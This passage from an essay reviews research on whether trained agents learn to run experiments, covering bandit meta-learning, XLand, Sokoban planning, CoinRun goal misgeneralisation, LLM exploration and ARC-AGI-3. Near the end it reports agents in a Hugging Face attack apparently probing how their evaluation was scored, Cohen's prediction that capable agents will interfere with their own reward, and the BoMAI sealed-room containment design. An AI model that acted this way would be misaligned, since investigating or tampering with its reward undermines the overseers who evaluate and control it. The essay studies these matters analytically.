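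Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, measured how close such networks come to the Bayes-optimal policy on 14 tasks simple enough to calculate it. Four were two-armed bandits, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two levers with unknown payouts. In one of these, each lever has a fixed chance of giving a reward of 1, and that chance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The agent gets 20 pulls, and then both chances change. An agent that ignored its results would win half its pulls on average, while one that knew the better lever in advance would win two thirds.

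Mikulik and colleagues trained the networks on the bandits for 100 million steps with an ordinary reinforcement learning method. For each task, they then compared the reward of ten separately trained networks with the Bayes-optimal agent's over 500 episodes. The networks differed early in training, but all ended up almost indistinguishable from the Bayes-optimal agent. Although they had trained only on episodes of 20 pulls, they were still doing well at 30 pulls in sample episodes.

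This evidence is unusually direct because it compares trained agents with an exact standard. For the bandits, though, the comparison counts only mistakes that lower reward. A network that tested the arms slightly too often would look almost perfect, much like the agent that won 46 games out of 50 when the best possible policy won 48.

Mikulik and colleagues also compared each network's memory with that of a Bayes-optimal agent, which only needs to remember how often each lever has won and lost in this bandit. They fitted a mapping from the network's memory to the Bayes-optimal agent's record after the same pulls. The Bayes-optimal agent did almost as well using the mapped record as it did using its own.

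The match was worse when they instead mapped the Bayes-optimal agent's record into the network's memory. They suspect that the networks store more than necessary. A win followed by a loss on the same lever leaves the same Bayes-optimal record as a loss followed by a win, but a network may store the two differently. An untrained network's memory often matched the Bayes-optimal record about as well as a trained network's did, probably because almost every history leaves an untrained network in a different state. The network may therefore hold the information needed for good decisions from the start, and training may teach it to use that information.

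Performance dropped sharply when the researchers replaced memory with a short window of recent steps. In some tasks, a window covering the whole episode almost restored performance.

Bandit tasks also make it easy to learn to experiment. Every pull reveals something about a lever, so even a network that acts at random gathers information, and training can begin by teaching it to use that information. Mikulik and colleagues caution that their conclusion holds when the network can represent the optimal policy and training converges to it, and that either condition may fail in more complex tasks.

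The result also depends on what the training rewards. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes changes to this kind of training that make agents sensitive to risk, or make them act differently when they recognise that they lack knowledge. A Bayes-optimal agent does neither, because it maximises only expected return.

### A simulated world with hidden rules

The largest of these experiments took place in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world full of coloured objects. The Adaptive Agents Team added rules about what happens when objects meet. For instance, when a yellow sphere and a black cube come close together, a purple cube might replace them. The agent often can't see some or all of the rules, so it has to discover them by trying things out.

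The agent, AdA, attempts each task in trials of 10 to 40 seconds and keeps its memory when the world resets after each trial. In training, it had one to six trials per task, and the tasks came from a pool of 25 billion. This setup is close to Cohen's series of video games, except that AdA receives a description of its goal at the start, so it has to work out how the world behaves but not what brings reward.

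The team tested AdA on 1,000 tasks it had never seen, and scored it against a version with extra training on those tasks. With more trials, AdA scored higher in its last trial on more than 80% of the tasks. The biggest improvement came from adding a second trial, but scores kept rising up to 13 trials.

In one task, some pairs of objects combine usefully and others lead to a dead end. AdA tries different combinations in the early trials. Once it finds the right one, it goes straight to those objects in later trials and gets faster at combining them. Given eight trials, it does almost as well as the version with extra training. This is hypothesis testing in the behavioural sense, since AdA's later actions depend on how its earlier attempts turned out.

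AdA may also adjust its behavior to the number of trials it has. When it had only one, it did as well as an agent trained entirely on single trials. An agent that always used its first trial to experiment, regardless of the reward it lost, would probably have done worse, as the habitual tester did in the one-round game. AdA receives information about the trial and the time, so it could have learned to adjust. But in many of these tasks, trying a combination may be the quickest way to succeed even in a single trial, in which case AdA would not need to behave differently.

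The team also compared AdA with people on 30 hand-made tasks. Both improved with practice, and AdA's median score rose at least as steeply as people's, though the people reported lag that may have lowered their scores. People solved a few tasks that AdA couldn't. One required using an object as a tool to move another object, which is extremely rare in XLand. AdA's skill at experimenting therefore didn't extend reliably to an unfamiliar kind of solution.

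These comparisons show that AdA learns from its trials about as quickly as people do. Measuring how close it comes to being Bayes-optimal would require calculating the Bayes-optimal policy, which is infeasible for a world this large.

### How much design AdA needed

AdA learned to run experiments without being programmed to, but many of the team's choices helped it learn this. The team tested several of these choices by changing one at a time.

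| Change to the design | Effect |
|---|---|
| A simple recurrent memory, without the ability to look up specific past moments | The agent failed to adapt |
| Training tasks drawn evenly from the pool, instead of chosen to suit the agent's current ability | Much lower scores, both on the first trial and after several |
| No smaller network to imitate early in training | A network with 265 million parameters did worse than one with 23 million |
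| A pool of 200 million tasks instead of 25 billion | Lower scores, especially on weaker tasks and for the larger network |
| Smaller networks, down to 6 million parameters | Lower scores, with a wider gap when the agent had more trials |
| At most 6 trials per task in training, instead of 24 | No further improvement after 13 trials |

The team trained only one network for most of these comparisons, because results varied little from run to run. The large network imitated a smaller one that had learned from scratch, so AdA had no human examples to copy.

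The effect of network size supports Cohen's expectation. A bigger network helped AdA on its first attempt, but it helped more when AdA had several trials and could learn from experience. The team notes, however, that the biggest network may not be the best choice given how much computation it needs.

The effect of task selection is harder to assign to either side. The most successful method kept returning to tasks where AdA's performance seemed furthest below what was possible. The team measured this shortfall on the last trial alone because they wanted tasks that were still challenging after AdA had had a chance to adapt. Nobody told AdA which experiments to run, but the team chose its training tasks with adaptation in mind. The training algorithm also had AdA predict its rewards a few steps ahead, so it learned from more than the reward itself.

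An earlier attempt suggests that these choices mattered. Alchemy, a 2021 benchmark that inspired XLand's rules, also requires an agent to discover how things work by experimenting. According to the Adaptive Agents Team, Alchemy's creators trained a small network with memory in the same general way, and it did only marginally better than a random rule of thumb. Memory and a task that rewards testing were evidently not enough, just as they weren't for the agents that never learned to read the bus map. Alchemy and XLand differ in too many ways to tell from this comparison what was missing.

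### Plans inside a Sokoban network

AdA's behaviour doesn't show whether it works out sequences of future actions internally. The best evidence of learned planning comes from much smaller networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable many moves before this becomes obvious.

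In *An investigation of model-free planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) designed a network with no built-in planning procedure and trained it with an ordinary method that uses no explicit model of the game. The network's memory is laid out as a grid, and the network can repeat its calculation several times before each move. They wanted the network to be flexible enough to represent many planning procedures, and relied on training to find one.

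The resulting agents played very well. When researchers gave a network extra time to compute by showing it the starting position ten times before its first move, the share of puzzles it solved rose by 4.7%. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) repeated the training and found that this benefit appeared within the first 70 million steps. With further training, the benefit grew on hard puzzles and shrank on medium ones, perhaps because the network no longer needed the extra time for the medium ones.

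If a network plays better with more thinking time, that suggests it plans, but complicated rules of thumb might also work better with more computation. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, therefore looked for plans inside a network of this type. They fitted simple formulas, called linear probes, to predict from the network's internal activity where the player would go and which way it would push each box. These predictions were far more accurate than predictions from the board alone. Together, they usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and they became more accurate when the network had extra time before moving.

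Bush and colleagues then edited the network's plans, changing the player's route in 200 levels and a box's route in another 200. Each level had a short route and a long one, and the network normally took the short one. They changed its internal activity to represent the long route and counted how often it solved the level using the long route. For comparison, they also made random changes of similar size.

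| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route, using the probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's route, random change | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, using the probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random change | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The edits are good evidence that the network uses the plans to make decisions, rather than producing them as a by-product of decisions it makes in some other way. Success rates for random changes varied widely, but on average they were well below the rates for deliberate edits. The plans also became readable at about the point in training when the network began to benefit from extra thinking time.

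Bush and colleagues say an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates their consequences and acts on the result. Their evidence that the network evaluates consequences is weaker than their evidence for the other two steps, because it consists mainly of examples in which the network seems to drop a blocked route and find another.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, describe a mechanism that could explain these examples. In a similar network, they found that parts of the memory, which they call path channels, each represent movement in one direction. High activity in a channel at a given square means that a box or the player will leave that square in that channel's direction.

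The network builds routes from both the boxes and the targets, one square at a time. When a route runs into a wall, negative activity spreads back along it and erases the last few steps, which lets an alternative develop. Competing routes also suppress one another until only the strongest is left. Nobody programmed this search, and it differs from the searches programmers usually build into game-playing agents.

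Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether the network relies on these channels by repeatedly erasing what the channels had stored from earlier steps. Doing this to all 59 path channels lowered the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. The larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference, because erasing a random 37 of them still lowered the share by 41.3%.

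They also used the mechanism to get the network, which had trained only on boards ten squares wide, to solve a level forty squares wide. To do this, they made the connections that extend routes 1.4 times as strong. They found the same kind of structure in four other networks that they trained separately. They couldn't interpret 21 of the channels in the main network.

This is good evidence that training can turn a network into a planner, which Hubinger and colleagues had considered possible but hard to achieve. The network's structure probably made planning easier to learn. Its memory has the same layout as the board, so a rule for extending a route by one square can work everywhere. But Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a version of the network without repeated calculation, in a different type of network that plays Sokoban, and in a small version of Pac-Man. They say it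 is an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

Sokoban is also an example of what Cohen calls optimal control, except that the network had to learn the rules during training. The whole board is visible, and every move has a predictable result. The network has to find a route, but it never has to decide whether information is worth the effort of getting it. The bandit networks make that decision almost perfectly, but their tasks have only two levers and so require little planning of long action sequences. No experiment described here shows both abilities in the same network.

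### Running past the coin

The clearest cases of agents failing to test their assumptions come from CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of each level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, the only source of reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Di Langosco et al., 2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then moved it to random places.

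The trained agents could still get past the obstacles, but they often ran to the end of the level and missed the coin. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what brought reward in training. In the original levels, getting the coin and getting to the end led to the same reward, so training didn't favour one goal over the other.

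Di Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels, and the agents ignored it less often as the share of such levels grew. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the original experiment with the same result. It also found that agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of each level went on to collect coins anywhere.

Training on more varied levels solves the problem in CoinRun because an agent that heads for the end will sometimes miss the coin, so it learns during training which goal is rewarded. It doesn't learn to test hypotheses. If a later game rewarded reaching the end and gave no reward for coins, an agent trained this way might make the opposite mistake. To learn to find out which goal is rewarded, it would need training in which the answer keeps changing, as it does with the two levers.

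### Is misgeneralisation a failure of hypothesis testing?

On the podcast Hear This Idea, Cohen described an agent that misgeneralises as "not open minded enough to entertain the truth". In his view, an agent whose past rewards fit two explanations shouldn't be certain of either. When the explanations predict different rewards, it should act on the more plausible one and change its behaviour if the reward doesn't come. An agent that can't do this is less capable, so he expects a limit to how advanced such agents can become.

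The loss of reward can be large. Suppose an agent plays 50 new levels in which the coin is always somewhere that a run to the end misses. An agent that always runs to the end collects no coins, while one that goes for the coin after its first failure collects 49. An agent that considered both explanations from the start could do even better by touching the coin on its way to the end. This would usually take only a few extra steps, so an agent with any serious doubt about which explanation is right should do it.

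But Cohen acknowledged that agents in some of these experiments probably can't see their reward once training is over, so they would have had no evidence to ignore. Cohen took this as another reason to expect agents that don't see reward after training to be of limited use in some settings.

*CoinRun* (2023) reports a way around this limitation. Its specially designed agent, ACE, kept learning in the new levels without any information about reward there, and still went for the coin. So designers can build an agent to cope with an ambiguous goal, though the standard agent trained on the same levels didn't learn to do this.

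Whether the standard agent was irrational depends on which prior we use to judge it. If the prior is the mix of training levels, a coin in the middle has probability zero, so the agent can be Bayes-optimal whatever it does there. Cohen's criticism assumes a broader prior, which gives some weight to levels the agent has never seen.

Considering both explanations earns an agent no extra reward on the original levels, so training on them does not favor that broader prior, however good the search is. Cohen's argument about capability applies once developers notice the failure, or when they train agents on tasks where the failure lowers the return. They can then add variety to the training, as the CoinRun researchers did, but they have to know or guess which of the agent's assumptions will fail.

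## Evidence from language models trained by reinforcement learning

The agents that ran past the coin had seen only CoinRun, so nothing in their experience suggested that the coin might move. A language model starts reinforcement learning with far more to draw on. Its developers first train it to predict enormous amounts of text, most of it written by people. They call this stage pretraining and its result the base model. The text includes laboratory reports, detective stories and programmers' accounts of hunting for bugs, so a model that predicts it well has to predict what people do when a guess is wrong. Developers start rewarding the model for solving problems only after pretraining.

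This makes it hard to tell where a skill came from. The networks that learned to test levers or combine objects had no human examples to copy. If a language model tests hypotheses after reinforcement learning, it may have learned to do so from the rewards, or it may have already learned to from human text and the rewards only made it do so more often.

Imitation and selection could also work together. In the ten-round game, training could stall if the agent initially stayed with a successful option less than about 5.6% of the time. Suppose a model starts at 50% because its pretraining text contains many examples of people sticking with what works. Testing would then raise its expected return by 0.8, and reinforcement learning would favour testing from the first step. Selection would produce an agent that tests, as Cohen expects, but only because imitation had already supplied the tendency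 to stay with a successful option.

The source of a model's planning ability may matter little for predicting how future models will behave, since developers normally pretrain them. It matters more for the claim that selecting for long-run success is enough by itself to produce that ability. It also affects what to expect in situations no human writer has described, where the model has nothing to imitate.

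### More reliable, or newly able?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether reinforcement learning gives language models abilities that their base models lack. They studied training on mathematics, programming and visual problems, where a program checks each answer and gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

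They compared models by letting them attempt each problem many times and counting the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. This method detects abilities that a single attempt would usually miss. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. The results below are for one model with seven billion parameters, tested on difficult mathematics problems that it had not trained on.

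| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Reinforcement learning nearly tripled the model's success rate on a single attempt, but the base model solved more problems when both models had 256 attempts per problem. Of the 30 problems in one competition, the base model solved 23 given enough attempts, and a trained version solved 19 of those 23. Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce but does not add new ways of reasoning.

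They also print a base model's answer to a question about how many residents of a town own four different things. The model first calculates a negative number of residents, then generates text rejecting this result as impossible, starts again and eventually reaches the correct answer, 73. Zhang and colleagues wanted to explain this kind of backtracking, which appears here before any reinforcement learning. The successful attempt contains two addition errors that happen to cancel, so it is better evidence of persistence than of sound reasoning.

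The evidence that training adds little at 256 attempts is stronger than the evidence that it lowers performance. When Yue and colleagues compared models trained with six different algorithms for a shorter period, all six scored within about two percentage points of the base model at 256 attempts, and some scored slightly higher.

We should expect some narrowing from training that rewards single attempts. Suppose one method solves 60% of problems, another solves the remaining 40%, and the model can't identify beforehand which one a problem needs. A model that picks a method at random solves half the problems on its first attempt and nearly all of them within ten. A model that always uses the first method solves 60% on its first attempt and never solves the rest. Training on single attempts rightly favours the second model, because variety has no value when there is only one try.

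Success on a single attempt is also the fairer measure of rational planning, because an agent's expected return depends on what it usually does. An agent that runs a sensible experiment in only one game out of a hundred misses nearly all the benefit of experimenting. In long tasks, greater reliability can amount to a new ability. If a task needs ten correct steps in a row and a base model gets each one right 30% of the time, it will succeed about six times in a million, so it would almost never succeed in 256 attempts. If training raises the rate to 90% per step, the model will succeed about a third of the time, although training has only strengthened steps it could already take.

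*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues for the opposite conclusion when models are trained with a curriculum, a set of tasks chosen or ordered to help the model learn. That would be consistent with AdA, where the choice of training tasks also mattered a great deal.

Yue and colleagues think pretraining both helps and limits the models they studied. There are so many possible texts that a model without pretraining would almost never produce a correct solution and earn a reward. But most of what a pretrained model tries resembles the text it was trained on. They suggest that models might find something new if they could act repeatedly and see the results. In the problems they used, the model gets no feedback until it has given its final answer, so it can't run experiments first.

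### Language models at the slot machines

Bandit problems do give the model that chance. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 choose repeatedly among five buttons, usually for 100 rounds. In the main version, one button gave a reward 60% of the time and each of the other four did so 40% of the time. They described the game in words, listed the results so far and asked for the next choice, without training the models further.

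With the simplest prompt, GPT-4 stopped choosing the best button altogether in more than 60% of the longer, 500-round games. A greedy rule, which tries each button once and then always picks the one with the highest average so far, fails in a similar way. In about 35% of games, the best button gives nothing on its only trial while at least one other button gives a reward. The other button's average then stays above zero, so the agent never goes back to the best one.

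The only combination of model and prompt that explored satisfactorily was GPT-4 with a hint that exploring was useful, an instruction to reason step by step, and a summary of each button's results calculated by the researchers. When they replaced the summary with the raw list of results, GPT-4 did not explore satisfactorily.

These models date from 2023, so their failures are weak evidence of what current models can do. The failures do show that a model doesn't automatically inherit a skill from text. GPT-4 could explore when the prompt suggested exploring and summarized past results, but training on human writing about experiments had not made it explore without that help.

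*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) investigated why this happens, using three sizes of Google's Gemma 2. In games with ten buttons and 50 rounds, the smallest model tried four buttons on average and the two larger ones tried six or seven. The models mostly settled on the best button they had tried.

When one button filled most of the recorded history, the smallest model, with two billion parameters, chose that button again up to 96% of the time, even if it gave low rewards. The largest, with 27 billion parameters, did this only 14% of the time. Schmied and colleagues suspect that the habit comes from pretraining, where continuing a repeated pattern is usually a good prediction. If so, imitation can teach a model habits that interfere with experimenting as well as habits that help.

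The largest model usually failed to press the right button even when it had worked out which one to press. The researchers asked it to apply a standard method that scores each button by its average reward plus a bonus, which is larger for buttons it has seldom tried. The model identified the highest-scoring button in 87% of cases. When its calculation was right, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best-scoring button among those it had already tried.

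### What rewards changed

Schmied and colleagues then trained the two smaller models by reinforcement learning on the rewards from the buttons. Both models lost less reward than before, and the smallest tried about 50% of the ten buttons, up from 40%. It also copied the most frequent button less often.

Partway through training, the smallest model tried fewer buttons than it had at the start, and it tried more only later. In the ten-round game, testing could also dip before it became worthwhile, but the cause may have been different.

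After training with ordinary rewards, the model still left half the buttons untried. When the researchers added a bonus of 1 for each new button during training, the model tried about 70% of the buttons and lost less reward overall. This bonus is special design in the sense of Zhang and colleagues, since it rewards the agent for exploring. In another experiment, the researchers made the models try every button at the start. The largest model then did almost as well as the standard method, so it could make good use of information once it had some.

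But the number of buttons tried is an imperfect measure of rationality. With 20 buttons and 50 rounds, the larger Gemma models tried fewer than half the buttons and still lost less reward than the standard method. Schmied and colleagues call this an artefact of the short games. By the definition used here, though, the length of the game should determine how much an agent explores, and an agent with two or three rounds per button may be right to leave many untried.

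*Training a Generally Curious Agent* (Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether learning to gather information in some kinds of task carries over to others. It uses ten kinds of task that require gathering information, including twenty questions, Battleship, Minesweeper and a murder mystery. A language model with eight billion parameters attempted each training task, usually 20 times. The researchers then trained the model to imitate its successful attempts and to prefer quick successes to slow successes and failures.

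The model improved at bandit problems even when the researchers left them out of its training. After 20 trial presses, it identified the best button 62% of the time, up from 42%. When the researchers left out other kinds of task, the model usually improved on those too, though it gained very little on Mastermind, the code-breaking game.

This supports Cohen's expectation that the habit of testing would spread, since nobody showed the model how to solve a bandit problem and it learned only from what had succeeded on other tasks. But the bandit result comes from a single test problem, and the researchers chose every training task because it rewards information gathering. They also used a simpler method related to reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from a fixed collection of its own attempts. They expected full reinforcement learning to work better. They say the method needs a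 base model that already succeeds sometimes, since otherwise there are no good attempts to select. This again raises the question of how much the trained model inherits from the base model.

### Rewarding later attempts

We can separate the effect of rewards from what the model inherits by starting with the same base model and changing how training rewards it. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang et al., 2025) compares two copies of a model with four billion parameters. One copy received ordinary reinforcement learning, which scores each attempt at a problem separately. The other, called LaMer, got up to three attempts at the same problem and could read its earlier attempts and its own written reflections on what went wrong. Success on a later attempt also counted towards the reward for earlier ones, with its value multiplied by 0.6 for each attempt of delay.

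Both copies used the same number of attempts for each training update. The table compares their success rates with that of the strongest ordinary method.

| Task | Ordinary, first attempt | Ordinary, within three | LaMer, first attempt | LaMer, within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6% | 44.1% | 42.4% | 55.9% |
| Minesweeper | 52.0% | 55.1% | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| Online shopping | 73.4% | 75.2% | 67.8% | 89.1% |

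LaMer's Minesweeper results look much like those of an agent that values information. Each attempt starts from the same position, so hitting a mine on the first attempt can help on the second. LaMer does worse than the ordinary agent at first and much better later. If we count only whether and when an agent succeeds, LaMer is the better choice when success on the second attempt is worth more than about 36% as much as success on the first. The ordinary agent does well at what its training rewarded, and below that threshold it is the better choice, so its reluctance to explore is not a mistake there.

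Ordinary training had also made the model's attempts more alike, as we would expect from the two-method example. LaMer's attempts stayed more varied than those, but less varied than the base model's. The base model's variety was of little use by itself, since the model solved at most 12% of the problems in any of the three tasks, even when it reflected on its failures between attempts.

LaMer differs from the ordinary agent in its memory and written reflections as well as its scoring, and how much each matters depends on the task. Without the reflections, LaMer's success rate in Sokoban fell to 34.8%, below the ordinary agent's. Its success rates without them in Minesweeper and shopping were 69.5% and 89.3%, still well above the ordinary agent's. The player can see everything in Sokoban, so an agent may gain more there from analysing its mistakes than from gathering information.

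LaMer also did better than the ordinary agent on unfamiliar tasks. In a simulated household described in text, Jiang and colleagues trained both agents on jobs such as cleaning and heating objects, then tested them on kinds of jobs they had not practised. When they had to cool an object and put it away, LaMer succeeded 81% of the time and the ordinary agent 58%.

This is the clearest evidence from language models that selection can produce more hypothesis testing than a model starts with. The researchers didn't tell LaMer which experiments to run, but they had to decide that later attempts would count, and how much. The best weight for later attempts was higher in Minesweeper than in the other two tasks. Training also took about twice as long because the attempts had to happen one after another, so developers have a practical reason to prefer the ordinary method.

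### Games without instructions

All of these experiments used small or old models. For the strongest recent models, the most relevant test is ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar turn-based games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The player gets no instructions, so it has to learn the rules and the goal by playing. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, people can solve all of the games.

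This is very close to the series of video games that Cohen proposed, and closer than XLand is, because the player has to discover the goal as well as the rules. An agent that assumes a fixed goal from the start will fail in most of the games.

Experimenting can also lower a model's score on the test, because ARC Prize scores a model partly by how many actions it needs compared with about 500 members of the public who played the games. The model isn't given this score or the method for calculating it. It receives only the new state of the game and the level it has reached, so moving up a level is its main evidence that it has guessed the goal correctly.

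The best scores rose very quickly during 2026.

| Month | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September, Standard harness | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| September, Provider Adapter harness | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% |

The March figure comes from the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* and reflects the foundation's rescoring of the models in April. The July figure comes from its page *Claude Opus 5*, and both September figures come from its page on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's strongest released model. A harness is the software that shows the model the game, passes the model's actions back to the game, and determines how much of its past the model can use.

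With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing many more actions than people, even in games they eventually solved. Astra's results look much more like those of an agent that picks its tests well and drops ideas that fail than those of an agent that tries things at random.

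Astra's notes also show it keeping track of rules, positions and unfinished plans in its own shorthand. In a separate trial, it could write and run programs, a tool that human players did not have. While playing a maze-like game with guards and moving patrols, it wrote one program to model the patrols and another to check its predictions against what happened. This is hypothesis testing in almost the everyday sense.

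The ARC-AGI-3 games are deterministic: the same action in the same situation always has the same result, so one well-chosen test can settle a question, as in the safe-or-unknown game. A five-button bandit is simpler in every other respect, but its payoffs are random, so the agent can conclude almost nothing from a single result and must keep deciding whether another try is worthwhile. ARC-AGI-3 is strong evidence that a model can form good hypotheses and test them efficiently, but weaker evidence that it correctly weighs noisy results or can tell when an experiment is too risky to run.

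### What the harness contributes

The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface and lets the model choose what notes to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning from one action to the next and condenses the history when it grows too long. The gap between the two harnesses was large at every reasoning setting.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
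|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better at the lowest reasoning setting with the Provider Adapter than at the highest with the Standard harness. Keeping earlier conclusions seems to have helped more than reasoning harder about each action from an incomplete record.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at that time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and condensed the history instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an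 interest in reporting a higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra showed a similar effect.

The model has the same parameters in both harnesses, so training can't explain the gap in scores. Training had already produced most of what the higher score required, but the Standard harness kept the model from using some of it. An agent that runs a good test but loses its reasons for running it may not know what the result means. Here, the policy is a property of the model and harness together, because the harness helps determine which past observations can affect the next action.

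It is debatable whether the harness counts as special design. It contains no list of hypotheses and no reward for testing them. OpenAI uses the same two settings in its products and trains its models to work with preserved reasoning, so for these models the Standard harness is the unusual condition. Still, someone had to provide the memory, as with the bandit networks.

The choice of harness also affects how much progress models appear to have made. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness alone, the rise from 7.8% to 62.7% is smaller but still very large.

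### Finding the cause

We can't tell from Astra's scores which part of its training taught it to experiment. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* describes the model as the product of years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. Any of these could have contributed, as could the model's size. OpenAI could also have trained it on many games that require the player to discover the rules, much as AdA was trained. Any developer can get a good idea of what to train on from the 25 public demonstration games.

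The same uncertainty applies to behaviour outside benchmarks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the OpenAI agents behind the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, seemed mainly to want to understand how their evaluation was scored. Cohen predicts that capable agents will investigate where their reward comes from. But the agents' curiosity about the scoring doesn't show that they valued the score for its own sake, or that reinforcement learning made them curious.

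METR, which studies the capabilities and risks of AI systems, has since proposed ways to find the cause of such behaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to search a model's training data for similar incidents. Ideally, they would also remove parts of that data and see how the behaviour changes.

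The same approach could separate imitation from selection. Developers could train copies of one base model on games that look alike, with testing earning extra reward for some copies and none for others. If only the first group became better at experimenting in new games, the rewards would be the cause. Jiang and colleagues made roughly this comparison with their small model. Measuring what the human text contributes would be harder, because developers would have to remove the accounts of people testing ideas and repeat the pretraining. Such accounts are so common that it may be impossible to remove them and still have a competent model.

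## Agents designed to look only a short way ahead

AdA and LaMer learned to experiment in tasks that lasted long enough for what a test revealed to make up for the reward lost by running it. The simplest way to remove an agent's reason to experiment is to make it count only its next reward, because what it learns from a test can only help it earn later rewards.

Such a myopic agent can be perfectly rational, because a shorter horizon changes its objective without affecting how well it reasons. In the ten-round game, it would decline the test every time and collect less than an agent that tested, but it was not trying to maximise the ten-round total.

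On Hear This Idea, Cohen discussed a dog that does tricks for treats. A real dog probably plans a little, because it has to be in the same room as its owner to earn treats. Cohen thought that one could in theory teach tricks to a myopic dog too, but that dog would have no reason to walk into the room.

A short horizon removes only the experiments that an agent runs to get later reward. *Sophisticated Inference* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2020) describes a slot machine with three arms. Either the left or the right arm pays and the other loses, and the player can't switch after choosing between them. The middle arm pays nothing but reveals which of the other two pays. To an agent that counts only its next winnings, all three arms look equally good. An agent that also values information for its own sake picks the middle arm, even if it never considers what it will do afterwards. So a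 designer who wants an agent that doesn't experiment also has to leave out rewards for curiosity, such as the bonus for untried buttons that Schmied and colleagues used.

### An agent in a sealed room

Cohen expects capable, far-sighted agents to interfere with their own reward, which gives him a reason to want short-sighted ones. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a theoretical agent called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step it displays text on a screen, and the operator types back a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. Each episode has a fixed number of steps, and BoMAI maximises only the current episode's reward.

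The room has one door, and no information can leave while the door is closed. If the operator presses the button to open it, the episode ends before the door moves, and BoMAI gets a reward of 0 for every remaining step. Suppose an episode has 100 steps and BoMAI is earning 0.5 per step. If it persuaded the operator to leave after step 20, it would lose 40 points. Anything the operator did outside on BoMAI's behalf would come too late to affect the rewards it counts, so it has no use for power in the outside world.

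The short horizon alone wouldn't keep BoMAI from experimenting, because an episode may still be long enough for a test to increase later rewards within it. BoMAI's way of planning limits experimenting more. Before each episode, it picks the explanation of the world that it finds most probable and plans as if that explanation were certain. If it gave the unknown option a 0.4 chance of being good, it would treat that option as worthless and never try it, however many rounds the episode had. It can still ask about things that its chosen explanation leaves open, perhaps including what the operator wants, but it doesn't plan tests of the explanation itself.

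A person takes over that job. In some episodes a human mentor, who is not the operator, chooses every action while BoMAI learns from the results. The probability that the mentor leads a given episode is

$$p = \min\{1,\ \eta \cdot IG\},$$

where $IG$ measures how much BoMAI expects the episode to change its beliefs about the world and about the mentor, and $\eta$ is a constant. The value of information has disappeared from BoMAI's own planning, and a separate rule puts some of it back. Cohen and colleagues found it surprisingly hard to write a rule under which exploration fades away but BoMAI still learns to do as well as the mentor.

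### What the proofs assume

The results about BoMAI's competence assume that its prior gives some probability to the true environment and to the mentor's true policy, and that its initial uncertainty is finite. Under these conditions, the squares of the exploration probabilities have a finite expected sum, because the total information BoMAI can expect to gain is finite. The expected information gain from an episode is at least the probability that the mentor leads it times the expected gain if the mentor does. The exploration rule makes that probability proportional to that gain, so each episode's expected gain is at least a constant times the square of the exploration probability.

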